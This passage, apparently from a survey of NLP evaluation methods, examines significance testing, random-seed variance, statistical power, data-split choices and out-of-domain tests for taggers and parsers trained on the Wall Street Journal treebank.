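Chance also affects the results on sections 22 and 24, so these two columns understate how often the winner really is better on the newspaper's text. The more serious problem is in the Brown column, where systems that had won on the *Journal* with a p-value near 0.05 won on other kinds of prose no more than half the time.

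### How choices produce significant results

A p-value of 0.05 limits false positives to 5 per cent only if researchers choose one comparison in advance. In *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) showed how much freedom researchers usually have to choose among comparisons. They ran LAPOS and the Stanford tagger, both trained on the *Journal*, on ten data sets ranging from spoken conversation to Twitter. Their token accuracy differed significantly on three sets, with LAPOS ahead on two and Stanford on one.

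But a researcher who could choose between token and sentence accuracy would find a significant difference on four of the ten test sets, and one who could also choose accuracy on unseen words would find one on nine. Choosing a maximum sentence length gave a significant difference on eight. On six sets, a difference that was significant on part of the data was no longer significant after Søgaard and colleagues added more.

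They also simulated comparisons between two samples from the same distribution. One planned test found a significant difference 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the expected 5. The rate rose to nearly 10 per cent with a free choice between two independent measures, and to 16 per cent with a further choice between two random halves of the data.

When few new ideas work, many significant results can be false even if every test is run perfectly. Søgaard and colleagues guessed that one idea beats the best existing system for every ten that do not, and that tests detect half of the real improvements. Out of 1,100 ideas, 100 would then be real improvements, and tests would detect 50 of them. Of the other 1,000 ideas, 50 (5 per cent) would pass by chance, so only half of the significant results would be true. To make 95 per cent of them true, the significance threshold would have to fall from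 0.05 to 0.0025.

These inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If one idea in three were a real improvement, 83 per cent of the significant results would be true, compared with 17 per cent if one in 51 were. The lower figure is more realistic on a saturated benchmark, where little remains to be gained.

### Luck in training

The tests so far compare two trained programs. But a neural network's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training sentences both depend on a number called the seed. Training the same design with a different seed produces a different program with a different score.

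Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, measured how much the random seed can change a system's score. They compared two systems that find names of people, places and organisations in text. The published F1 scores were 91.21 and 90.94, and the first system's developers had called their lead significant. Reimers and Gurevych retrained the first system with 86 seeds and the second with 41. The first scored between 89.99 and 91.00, always below its published score, with a median of 90.64. The second scored between 90.19 and 91.14, and its median of 90.81 was higher than the first system's, reversing the published order.

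Choosing the seed that scores best on the development text doesn't solve the problem. For the second system, the run with the best development score got 90.31 on the test text, while the run with the second-best got 91.00.

Reimers and Gurevych also trained 269 tagger designs twice each on the Penn Treebank, changing only the seed. The two runs typically differed by 0.17 points, and at most by 1.55. The researchers used only 500 training sentences, which kept accuracy at about 95 per cent, because they thought that improvements above 97 per cent would probably be due to chance. The differences should be smaller with the full training set. Pre-training probably reduces them too, as the nearly identical runs of the BART parser suggest.

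A significance test on one run of each design shows which of the two trained models is better, but not which design is better. To compare designs, Reimers and Gurevych recommend training each one several times and comparing the distributions of scores.

### How often researchers tested, and what they could have detected

Few papers tested significance properly. Dror and colleagues checked the long papers from the field's main conference in 2017. Of 180 papers with experiments, 63 reported a significance test, but 21 of these did not name the test and 6 used an unsuitable one, so only 36, or one in five, named a suitable test. Typical mistakes were using a t-test, which is for averages, on a measure such as F1, and using the bootstrap on a very small test set. Of the 110 papers that compared systems on several data sets, only 3 corrected for the higher chance of a false positive. In the field's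 main journal, 15 of 33 papers named a suitable test.

Testing is also of little use if the test set is too small to reveal the gains researchers hope for. An experiment's power is the chance that it will find a real difference significant, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. If two taggers disagree on 2,000 tokens of the tagging test set, the observed gap between them must be at least 88 tokens to be significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of observing such a gap, the better tagger needs a true lead of about 125 tokens (2.8 × √2000), or 0.1 of a percentage point. Many published gains in tagging were about that size or smaller.

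Smaller benchmarks are worse at detecting small gains. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated the smallest gain that researchers could reliably detect on each test in GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests. On SST-2, which tests whether film reviews are positive or negative, the best system had reached 97.2 per cent, about the same accuracy as a Wall Street Journal tagger. With only 1,821 items, the test could reliably detect gains of 1.02 points or more, but papers that claimed a new record had gained 0.57 points on average, or about ten items. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 per cent of the claimed improvements across GLUE came from comparisons with enough statistical power. They advised the field to enlarge or retire SST-2 and a similarly small test of paraphrases.

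Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. If a tagger's true lead is 40 tokens and the threshold is 88, the lead reaches significance in only about 14 per cent of samples, and in those it looks more than twice as large as it is. Card and colleagues warn that a significant result from a weak experiment can even favour the worse system.

### Why a string of records overstates progress

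Journals and conferences seldom publish a system that fails to beat the record, so published scores are usually lucky ones. To estimate the size of this effect for tagging, suppose ten groups build equally good taggers, and any two of them tag 2,000 tokens differently. By chance, the highest-scoring tagger will get about 49 more tokens right than the average, or 0.04 of a percentage point. If only that group publishes, the record rises even though its tagger is no better than the rest.

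Gorman and Bedrick's retraining is consistent with this. NLP4J's published score was 0.32 points above Stanford's, but its lead after retraining was only 0.07. Differences in settings may explain part of the drop. The total gain from TnT to Flair shrank much less, from 1.39 points as published to 1.28 after retraining. So selection can distort the order of neighbouring systems, but it can't account for two decades of progress.

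Reusing the same test set adds to the problem. When researchers keep a design because it did well on section 23, they are using that section as development data, and later designs inherit the choice. O'Connor wrote in *p-values, CDF’s, NLP etc* that the field had presumably over-optimised on the *Journal* through 15 years of doctoral theses. If twenty groups each test a useless idea at the 5 per cent level, and their results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets a significant gain.

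The Bonferroni correction, the standard remedy for multiple testing, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For twenty tests this gives 0.0025, the same threshold that Søgaard and colleagues reached by a different method. But the correction can't cover every attempt, because nobody knows how many unpublished ones preceded a record. Gorman and Bedrick instead checked the rankings by re-splitting the corpus, and not all of the rankings were reproduced.

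### What significance leaves open

A lead of 88 tokens on the tagging test set can be statistically significant but still trivial, since it amounts to one word in every 62 sentences. With a large enough test set, any difference becomes significant, however small. Significance testing also relies on the gold labels being correct, so it can't distinguish a better tagger from one that copies more of the annotators' mistakes.

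A gap that fails the significance test does not show that two systems are equally good, because the test set may be too small to detect a difference. To claim practical equivalence, researchers have to fix in advance a margin that is too small to matter. Whether or not the gap passes the test, a confidence interval for it is more informative than a p-value. For LAPOS and Stanford, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.20 of a point.

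### Error bars for language models

Recent guidance for language models repeats much of this advice, because people still rank models by the highest score. Miller recommends reporting standard errors, clustering them where questions come in related groups, and comparing models question by question. Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. In a worked example, detecting a three-point difference with 80 per cent power takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example contains an arithmetic slip in the variance. Correcting it gives about 730 questions, which is the same order of magnitude.

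Most language models generate answers by random sampling, so unlike taggers, they may answer the same question differently each time. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice and averaging the results lowers the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times lowers it by half. Repetition cannot lower it by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, uses paired differences and runs every configuration three times to check that the comparisons are stable.

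Published error bars may still be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. A gap that appears to be three standard errors wide would then be only 1.2 to 1.8 standard errors wide, which is not significant.

Authors also differ in what their error bars mean. A conference checklist in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) requires them to state whether a bar shows the standard deviation, which measures the spread between runs, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. With five runs, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation.

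*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that scores vary with the wording of the prompt, the model that grades the answers and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Adding questions does not reduce this variation, so a confidence interval based only on the number of questions narrows as the test grows but still leaves this variation out.

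## 2019 to 2021: standard splits, random splits and deliberately hard splits

A confidence interval for a tagger's score accounts for chance in the choice of test sentences but not training sentences, though a tagger trained on different sentences would make different mistakes. Michael Collins's split of the *Journal* text is one of many possible splits, and by 2019 researchers had been evaluating taggers on it for 17 years. Gorman and Bedrick suspected that some published improvements depended on that particular split, so they repeated the comparison on others.

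### Six taggers on twenty random splits

They picked nine taggers from 2000 to 2018 that had each claimed a record. Three of these (SVMTool, MElt and Morče/COMPOST) failed to compile or crashed. The other six were TnT, Collins, LAPOS, Stanford, NLP4J and Flair, whose token accuracies all differed significantly on the standard split. OOV accuracy, sentence accuracy and token accuracy on a second corpus, OntoNotes, put them in the same order:

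| Tagger | OOV accuracy | Sentence accuracy | Token accuracy on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT | 85.91 | 47.71 | 96.22 |
| Collins | 87.89 | 54.41 | 96.79 |
| LAPOS | 88.74 | 56.02 | 97.09 |
| Stanford | 90.60 | 57.10 | 97.14 |
| NLP4J | 91.48 | 57.56 | 97.42 |
| Flair | 92.87 | 61.11 | 97.90 |

The last column comes from the *Journal* part of OntoNotes, which has about 900,000 tokens and leaves out most of the repetitive market reports. Gorman and Bedrick used it because, by their account, one experienced annotator had tagged all of it, so differences between annotators could not affect the result. The tags may have been revised less than that suggests. Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues (2012) write in *OntoNotes Release 5.0* that they took the newswire trees "with few changes" from the Penn Treebank, and Bies and colleagues note that known errors remained in the OntoNotes version.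 On this text, the gap between LAPOS and Stanford was no longer significant (p = 0.14).

Next, Gorman and Bedrick shuffled the sentences of each corpus and cut them at random into 80 per cent for training, 10 for development and 10 for testing. They retrained all six taggers, ran McNemar's test on each pair and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. After the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the threshold for significance was 0.0025. This is how often the newer tagger was significantly better:

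| Pair | Gap on the standard split (points) | Treebank, splits out of 20 | OntoNotes, splits out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, then Collins | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, then LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, then Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, then NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, then Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

The size of a gap on the standard split was a poor predictor of whether it would persist on random splits of the treebank. Of the three small gaps in the middle of the table, the largest almost vanished, while the other two remained on nearly every random split.

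Gorman and Bedrick concluded that Stanford's lead over LAPOS was "overfit to the standard split". The OntoNotes result supports this, since Stanford scored lower than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 random splits. The treebank result is weaker evidence, since Stanford scored lower on only 2 of the 20. With a significance threshold of 0.0025, and about 1,800 tokens on which the taggers disagree in a test set of some 117,000, a lead must reach about 128 tokens to be significant, so a real lead of 60 or 80 tokens would almost always fail the test.

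Stanford's lead may have shrunk because random splits leave fewer unknown words in the test set. On the standard split, its higher accuracy on unknown words accounts for about 68 tokens, two-fifths of its lead. In that split, *asbestos* occurs 15 times in a single training article and once in the test set. Shuffling scatters the sentences of such an article across all three parts, so a word in the test sentences is more likely to occur in training too. Gorman and Bedrick gave this as the probable reason why all the taggers scored slightly higher on random splits.

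### What the six taggers could do together

The taggers' errors differ more than one would expect from their scores. Gorman and Bedrick imagined an ensemble that is right whenever at least one of the six taggers is right. This ensemble would score 98.90 per cent, 1.16 points above Flair. On about 1,500 test words, roughly half of Flair's errors, at least one older tagger gave the gold label. All six taggers were wrong on about 1,430 words.

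Nobody can build this ensemble, because picking the right tagger for each word requires knowing the correct tag. It also gets credit whenever one of the six taggers reproduces an annotator's mistake, which is probably why it scores slightly above the rough noise ceiling of 98.5 to 98.8 per cent.

To find where the taggers disagreed most, Gorman and Bedrick treated them as six annotators and measured their agreement on each sentence with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. By far the most common source of disagreement was text that looks like a headline. In *Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers*, the taggers' only errors were to label ordinary words as proper nouns:

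| Tagger | Words wrongly labelled as proper nouns |
|---|---|
| TnT | *Chicken*, *Chains*, *Ruffled* |
| Collins | *Chicken*, *Chains*, *Ruffled*, *Loss* |
| LAPOS | *Chicken*, *Chains*, *Ruffled*, *By*, *Loss* |
| Stanford | *Chicken* |
| NLP4J | *Chicken*, *Chains*, *Ruffled*, *Loss* |
| Flair | none |

Several of the taggers rely heavily on capital letters to recognise proper nouns, and headlines capitalise almost every word. Most of the other disputed sentences contained ordinary ambiguities, such as *lining* in *a silver lining for the*, which two taggers labelled as a gerund.

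### Giving equality a probability

Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, turned to Bayesian statistics, which, unlike a significance test, can give a probability to equality as well as to a win for either side. They ran the same six taggers on the same two corpora and adapted a method from Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*. It works as follows:

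1. Cut the corpus at random into ten equal parts. Train a tagger on eight of them, tune it on one and test it on the last. Rotate the parts until each has served once as the test set. This is ten-fold cross-validation.
2. Repeat this with 20 different random cuts, which gives 200 scores for each tagger on each corpus.
3. For each pair of taggers, subtract one tagger's score from the other's in every run.
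4. Fit a hierarchical model, which is a model with two levels. On the lower level, the 200 differences from corpus *i* scatter around a true difference for that corpus, δᵢ. On the upper level, the true differences of all corpora scatter around a general difference, δ₀.
5. Draw 50,000 plausible settings of the upper level. For each, calculate how likely each tagger is to win on a new corpus by more than a chosen margin, and how likely the gap is to stay inside the margin. Credit the draw to the likeliest of the three outcomes.
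6. Report the share of draws credited to each outcome as its probability.

On the upper level the model uses a Student distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, so that one unusual corpus does not distort the rest. On the lower level it has to allow for the fact that the 200 runs are not independent, because any two of them share most of their training text. Corani and colleagues set the correlation between runs at ρ = 1/k, where k is the number of parts, so ρ is 0.1 here. In the simpler test for a single data set that uses the same correction, the standard error of the average difference is

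SE = s√(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)),

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. With 200 runs this comes to 0.34s. If the runs were independent it would be 0.07s, so 200 overlapping runs tell a researcher about as much as nine independent ones.

For the margin, Szymański and Gorman took the width of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about 0.2 of a point of token accuracy. Two taggers therefore count as practically equivalent if they differ on fewer than 210 tokens of a treebank test part, or 162 of an OntoNotes one. The results for token accuracy, in per cent, were:

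| Pair | Older tagger better | Practically equivalent | Newer tagger better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT and Collins | 16.8 | 0.3 | 82.9 |
| Collins and LAPOS | 11.6 | 61.7 | 26.7 |
| LAPOS and Stanford | 9.9 | 82.2 | 7.9 |
| Stanford and NLP4J | 20.6 | 12.2 | 67.2 |
| NLP4J and Flair | 15.0 | 5.5 | 79.5 |
| TnT and Flair | 15.8 | 0.0 | 84.2 |

Szymański and Gorman ranked the taggers as TnT < Collins ≈ LAPOS ≈ Stanford < NLP4J < Flair, which puts three taggers published over nine years at the same rank.

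The probabilities need careful reading, as the last row shows. Flair beat TnT by 1.28 points on the treebank's standard split and by 1.68 on that of OntoNotes, yet the method gives TnT a 16 per cent chance of doing better on a new corpus. This is probably because the upper level estimates how much results vary between corpora from only two of them, so it has to allow for a lot of variation. Flair's 80 per cent chance of beating NLP4J is therefore close to the most that any tagger could get. The highest probability for token accuracy is 89 per cent, for Stanford against TnT, and no pair reached the 95 per cent that Corani and colleagues require for a verdict. The two corpora also consist largely of the same articles. Szymański and Gorman acknowledge that their estimates hold only if the data sets are representative of the intended population.

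### The margin decides the verdict

Szymański and Gorman chose their margin so that readers could compare the results with the earlier study. The margin depends on the width of a confidence interval, which narrows as the test set grows. With a test set four times as large, the margin would halve, and some taggers would no longer count as equivalent, even though the taggers themselves had not changed.

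The conclusion depends heavily on the margin chosen. Corani and colleagues suggest one percentage point as a default for comparing classifiers. On the treebank's standard split, only TnT and Flair are more than a point apart, so this default would treat nearly all the tagging progress of two decades as practically irrelevant. With a margin of 0.05, even Stanford's lead of 0.13 over LAPOS would fall outside the equivalent range. On unknown words, where the margin was two to three points, NLP4J and Flair had a 62 per cent chance of being equivalent, though Flair led by 1.4 points on the standard split.

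Studies of other systems have also found that results depend on the margin chosen. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compares models that combine several kinds of data with models that use only one. The probability that CoupledMamba beats the best single-source model is 0.79 with a margin of half a point, 0.72 with one point and 0.37 with two. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tried six margins on nine comparisons of language model scores. One comparison came out as equivalent with the narrowest margin, and all nine did with the widest.

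Corani and colleagues accept that no limits are uniquely correct and advise anyone in doubt to show results for several. Szymański and Gorman would prefer a margin with a practical meaning, such as the amount by which human annotators differ, or the error rate that a program using the tags can tolerate. By the first margin, all six English taggers are equivalent, because the students in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues disagreed on 4.35 per cent of tags. The second is more informative but requires a separate experiment for every use of the tags, because a parser may well tolerate errors that a search engine would not.

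### Are random splits too easy?

Gorman and Bedrick had proposed random splits to counter overfitting to a standard one. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, agreed that the field had overfitted but thought that random splits made the estimates worse. In their view, systems should be compared on text that users will want to process, and a random part of the old corpus is a poor substitute. van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, gives a concrete reason, which is that shuffling is likely to put sentences from the same document in both the training and the test data.

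Søgaard and colleagues compared several ways of splitting with the best substitute they could find for real use, which was new text of a similar kind. Besides standard and random splits, they made two deliberately hard ones:

- A heuristic split sends the longest sentences, about 10 per cent of the data, to the test part. Every test sentence is then longer than any sentence the system learned from.
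- An adversarial split makes the test part as unlike the training part as possible. The measure of unlikeness is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. Finding the worst possible split would take far too long, so the program approximates it. It treats each sentence as a point in space, picks one at random and puts that sentence and its nearest neighbours in the test part. The training data thus loses a whole cluster of similar sentences. The researchers averaged five such splits.

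They tried this on seven tasks. Because a score on easy text and a score on hard text are not directly comparable, they reported the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system removed, (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the system's score and b the baseline's. For most tasks the baseline is a random guess. In per cent, with higher numbers better:

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New text |
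|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging the *Journal* | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's vector | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Writing headlines | 9.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Predicting emojis | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
| Classifying news | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The seventh task was to predict how much editing a machine translation needs, with performance measured by error. The error was 0.63 on random splits, 0.62 on the longest sentences, 0.71 on adversarial splits and 0.77 on new text.

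Random splits overestimated performance on new text on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits overestimated it on four and underestimated it on three, but usually by less. The mean squared error was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits that tested on the longest sentences and 0.011 for adversarial splits. Detecting swapped words, which every kind of split predicted badly, accounts for more than half of the random splits' error, but leaving that task out does not change the order. Five tasks had standard splits, which were slightly closer than random splits on four and much further off on the editing task.

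In tagging, the system made 3.8 per cent as many errors as the baseline on random splits and 7.3 per cent as many on new text, so random splits underestimated its relative error by about half. The figure on adversarial splits was 5.6 per cent, about halfway between the two.

The new text for tagging, the Xinhua section of OntoNotes, may not have been the same kind of text as the *Journal*. It belongs to the English half of a parallel Chinese and English collection, so it is probably translated from reports by a Chinese news agency. Søgaard and colleagues answer that a simple classifier could tell it from the treebank's development sections only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the treebank's own test sections. They concede that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result. OntoNotes also follows later conventions, including a separate tag for hyphens,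 which a tagger trained on the original treebank cannot produce. Some of the extra errors may therefore be differences in labelling. Taggers lose far more accuracy on text that is plainly of another kind, such as social media posts.

Testing only on random splits could also lead a researcher to choose a system that does worse on new text. Removing the tagger's final CRF layer, which scores pairs of neighbouring tags, lowered the result on random splits from 96.2 to 95.2. On the new text, the version without the layer did significantly better, with 93.0 against 92.7.

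For some tasks, part of the problem was change over time. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline generator on news from 1994 to 1998 and another on news from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on news from 2004. The one trained on older news had about half the other's advantage over copying the first sentence. One change between the two periods was that *US* had largely replaced *U.S.* A random split mixes the years and hides such changes.

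### Evidence on the other side

*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) later found that model rankings from random splits held on separate test data more often than rankings from adversarial splits. The task was to divide words into meaningful parts, such as *avocados* into *avocado* and *s*, in 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. Liu and Dorr set aside a test sample, split the rest either randomly or adversarially, and ranked four models on the split. The ranking held on the test sample in 91.5 per cent of cases for random splits and 90.3 per cent for adversarial ones. When the test sample was itself adversarial, the figures were 78.7 and 75.8 per cent.

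The gaps are small, and the set-up helps to explain them. All the data for a language came from one source, so the sample was never new text in the sense that the Xinhua reports were. With randomly drawn samples, random splits predicted the models' scores almost exactly, while adversarial splits underestimated them. With adversarial samples, random splits overestimated F1 by about 0.15 and adversarial splits by about 0.09. A split predicts best when it resembles the new text, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and Dorr add that a split that estimates a system's score more closely may still be no better at ranking systems.

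Adversarial splits also vary widely in how much they lower scores. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) collects 31 splitting methods in one software library and applies eight adversarial ones to five text classification tasks, where accuracy fell by as much as 36.1 points. On an entity tagging task, one of the methods lowered F1 by 14.1 points and another by only 1.0. On the film review test SST-2, one method produced training and test parts that a program could tell apart almost perfectly, yet accuracy did not fall. The parts differed mainly in sentence length, which made little difference to the classifier. Larson and Shah recommend trying more than one method.

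### What each split estimates, and what it costs

| Split | What its score estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | accuracy on other articles from the same source | researchers have chosen designs by it for years |
| Random, repeated | average accuracy on unseen sentences from much the same articles | too optimistic about new text |
| Longest sentences | accuracy on sentences longer than any in training | covers one kind of difficulty |
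| Adversarial | accuracy on an unfamiliar corner of the same corpus | depends on the measure of distance |
| New sample | accuracy on text like the new sample | someone has to collect and label it consistently |

Søgaard and colleagues would prefer several independent test sets, with hard splits as a fallback. Gorman and Bedrick asked only that anyone claiming a new record report corrected significance tests on random splits alongside the standard result.

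Either way, researchers have to train every system many times. Gorman and Bedrick needed a computing grid to retrain Flair 20 times on each corpus and doubted that many researchers could do the same. Szymański and Gorman's design requires 200 runs per tagger per corpus, or 2,400 in all.

Parsing scores also vary with the random seed and the data split. Çöltekin (2020), in *Verification, Reproduction and Replication of NLP Experiments*, retrained one dependency parser on 90 treebanks in many languages, ten times with different random seeds and ten times on random splits. The gap between the best and worst LAS averaged 1.30 points across seeds and 2.25 across splits. In a 2018 competition, the same parser had been less than 0.20 points from the parsers ranked next to it, so the choice of seed could have changed its rank. The published score was lower than all ten random-split scores on 53 treebanks,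 higher than all ten on 4, and within their range on 33.

If every paper makes its own random splits, readers also can't compare its scores with those of earlier papers without rerunning the earlier systems. When Gorman and Bedrick tried this, a third of the systems would not run. Çöltekin thinks random splits are still worth using, because a comparison on one fixed test set is fair but not necessarily meaningful. Publishing random splits for everyone to use would make scores comparable again, but van der Goot points out that researchers would then start overfitting to those splits.

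Van der Goot sees the number of systems tested as the deeper problem. If a test set stays reliable for only a limited number of evaluations, it will need replacing sooner when each paper runs more models on it. In a sample of 100 papers from the field's main conference in 2010, half had tested fewer than four new models on the test data, compared with a quarter in a sample from 2020. Neural networks contribute to this increase. Researchers use the development data to decide when to stop training them, which makes that data unreliable for choosing between designs, so they compare designs on the test data instead. Van der Goot proposes adding a fourth part to the data split, a tuning set, for deciding when to stop. Researchers can then compare designs on the development data again and keep the test set for the final check. In trials with two parsers on nine treebanks, final scores with and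 without the tuning set did not differ significantly.

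## 2001 to 2025: the same systems on other text and on chosen hard sentences

However researchers split the *Journal* text, they train and test on newspaper articles from 1989. Even an adversarial split only moves unusual sentences from the same corpus into the test set. Two other kinds of test can show whether the systems that lead on the *Journal* text also lead elsewhere. An out-of-domain test runs a trained system, without further training, on another kind of text, such as fiction or product reviews. A challenge set consists of sentences chosen because they are hard or because analyzing them correctly depends on one particular distinction.

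### From newspaper to fiction

Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, compared a parser trained on the *Journal* with the same parser trained on the Brown Corpus. The Brown trees cover about 25,000 sentences, mostly from fiction such as mysteries, romances and science fiction. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, give the F1 scores from that study, for sentences of up to 40 words:

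| Training text | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | *Journal* | 86.4 |
| *Journal* | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| both | Brown | 84.3 |

The parser lost 5.8 points when it moved from the newspaper to fiction. Training on Brown recovered 3.4 of them, although the Brown training set is less than half the size of the *Journal* one. The other 2.4 points may come from the smaller training set or from harder sentences. Adding the whole *Journal* training set to the Brown one raised the score by only 0.3 points.

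McClosky and colleagues addressed the concern that parsers had improved by adapting more closely to the *Journal*. Charniak's parser scored 89.7 on the *Journal* and 82.9 on Brown. Adding a reranker trained only on *Journal* text raised the Brown score to 85.2. They then used self-training, in which a parser learns from its own analyses of unlabelled text. Self-training on 2.5 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times* raised the Brown score to 87.8. A parser and reranker trained on Brown trees scored 88.4, so newspaper text alone had closed most of the gap. The same two steps helped less on transcribed telephone conversations, which differ more from newspaper text, raising the score only from 74.0 to 77.0.

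### Web text in 2012

*Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* (Petrov and McDonald, 2012) describes a competition in which 11 groups entered 20 systems. The groups could train their systems on 30,060 parsed *Journal* sentences and a large amount of unlabelled web text. The test sentences came from a question-and-answer site, newsgroups and reviews of local businesses.

The best constituency parser scored 90.5 on the *Journal* and averaged 83.5 on the web text. The Berkeley parser, with no adaptation, fell from 88.2 to 77.1. Tagging accuracy fell about as much, though many considered tagging a solved problem. The tagger with the best *Journal* score, 97.76 per cent, got 91.32 per cent on the web text, so its error rate there was almost four times as high.

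Unknown words were two to two and a half times as common in the web text as in the *Journal* test text. Web writers also use capitals and punctuation inconsistently, and they write more questions, commands and fragments than journalists do. Most systems did worst on the question-and-answer site, which Petrov and McDonald considered the least like the newspaper.

### Neural parsers on three other treebanks

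Neural parsers have many more adjustable parameters than the earlier ones, so they might have fitted the newspaper more closely and lost more elsewhere. Fried and colleagues tested this by running parsers trained only on *Journal* trees on the Brown Corpus, on the Genia corpus of biomedical abstracts and on the treebank from the 2012 competition:

| Parser | *Journal* | Brown | Genia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
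| Berkeley | 90.06 | 84.64 | 79.11 | 77.38 |
| In-order | 91.47 | 85.60 | 80.31 | 79.07 |
| BLLIP | 91.48 | 85.89 | 79.63 | 79.91 |
| Chart | 93.27 | 88.04 | 82.68 | 82.22 |
| Chart with BERT | 95.64 | 93.10 | 87.54 | 88.72 |
| In-order with BERT | 95.71 | 93.53 | 87.75 | 89.27 |

The neural in-order parser and the non-neural BLLIP score the same on the *Journal* and within a point of each other everywhere else, so the neural parser was no more dependent on its training text than BLLIP.

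Apart from that tie, a better *Journal* score came with a better score on every other corpus. But the relative gap in error between the *Journal* and other text grew. The chart parser's error (100 minus F1) rose 164 per cent, from 6.73 on the *Journal* to 17.78 on web text, while the Berkeley parser's rose 128 per cent. Fried and colleagues concluded that some of the progress on the *Journal* had come at the expense of generalisation.

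That wording is too strong, because scores rose on every kind of text. From the Berkeley parser to the chart parser, F1 rose by 3.2 points on the *Journal*, 3.4 on Brown, 3.6 on Genia and 4.8 on the web. The relative gap still grew, because the chart parser made a third fewer errors on the *Journal* but only a fifth fewer on the web.

BERT removed 35 per cent of the chart parser's errors on the *Journal*, 37 per cent on the web, 42 per cent on Brown and 28 per cent on Genia. It did not consistently help more on unfamiliar text, although it had learned from a much wider range of text than newspapers. Fried and colleagues suggest that the differences depend on how close each corpus is to the books and Wikipedia articles from which BERT learned, since Brown is mostly fiction and Genia is biomedical. They also note a possible confound, since fine-tuning BERT on *Journal* trees may have biased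 it towards the newspaper.

Even with BERT, the best parser scored lower on web text than the 2007 Berkeley parser had scored on the *Journal*. The drop was larger in Chinese. With BERT, a parser trained on Chinese newswire scored 91.8 on its own test set but 75.9 on broadcast conversations, where BERT removed only a quarter of the parser's errors.

### A newer test with five kinds of text

Cui and colleagues helped build the Multi-domain Constituency Treebank (MCTB), published in 2022. It has about 1,000 test sentences from each of five sources: chats about Wikipedia topics, Reddit posts, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, novels and stories from Project Gutenberg, and Amazon reviews. Linguistics students drew the trees according to the Penn guidelines, at about 25 sentences an hour.

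Cui and colleagues compared the chart parser with a version that had an extra training task, which was to predict which phrases stand side by side inside a larger phrase. Both used BERT and learned only from the *Journal*:

| Test text | Chart parser | With the extra task |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | 95.72 | 95.92 |
| Law | 92.08 | 95.43 |
| Biomedical (Genia) | 86.61 | 86.43 |
| Dialogue | 86.30 | 89.85 |
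| Forum | 86.29 | 88.52 |
| Literature | 86.10 | 90.75 |
| Reviews | 83.88 | 88.10 |

The ordinary chart parser made roughly three times as many errors on most of these texts as on the *Journal*. Legal judgments were the exception, perhaps because they are edited formal prose, like news articles.

Adding the extra task raised scores by only 0.20 points on the *Journal* but by an average of three points on the other six texts. If that is right, systems that score almost the same on section 23 can differ widely on other text. But the gain is absent on biomedical text, the only one of the six that Cui and colleagues did not annotate themselves, so another group should repeat the comparison.

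In *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4 trees from the five kinds of text with some or most of the words removed, and had it fill in new ones. This produced 10,000 extra training trees whose structure was valid from the start. The ordinary chart parser averaged 87.14 on the five texts, and the version trained with the new trees averaged 88.52, which Guo and colleagues call the best result so far. They leave out the 2022 scores of Cui and colleagues, which average 90.53 on the same texts. They describe parsing across domains as still unsolved, and both averages support that.

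### When the labels differ as well as the text

A parser loses some points on a new corpus only because the corpus's annotators followed different conventions. The web treebank follows those of OntoNotes, which bracket noun phrases very differently from the original Penn Treebank. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, the web treebank's annotators also had additional guidelines for constructions that were new in web text. A parser trained on the original *Journal* trees will lose points wherever it correctly applies an older rule that the web treebank does not follow.

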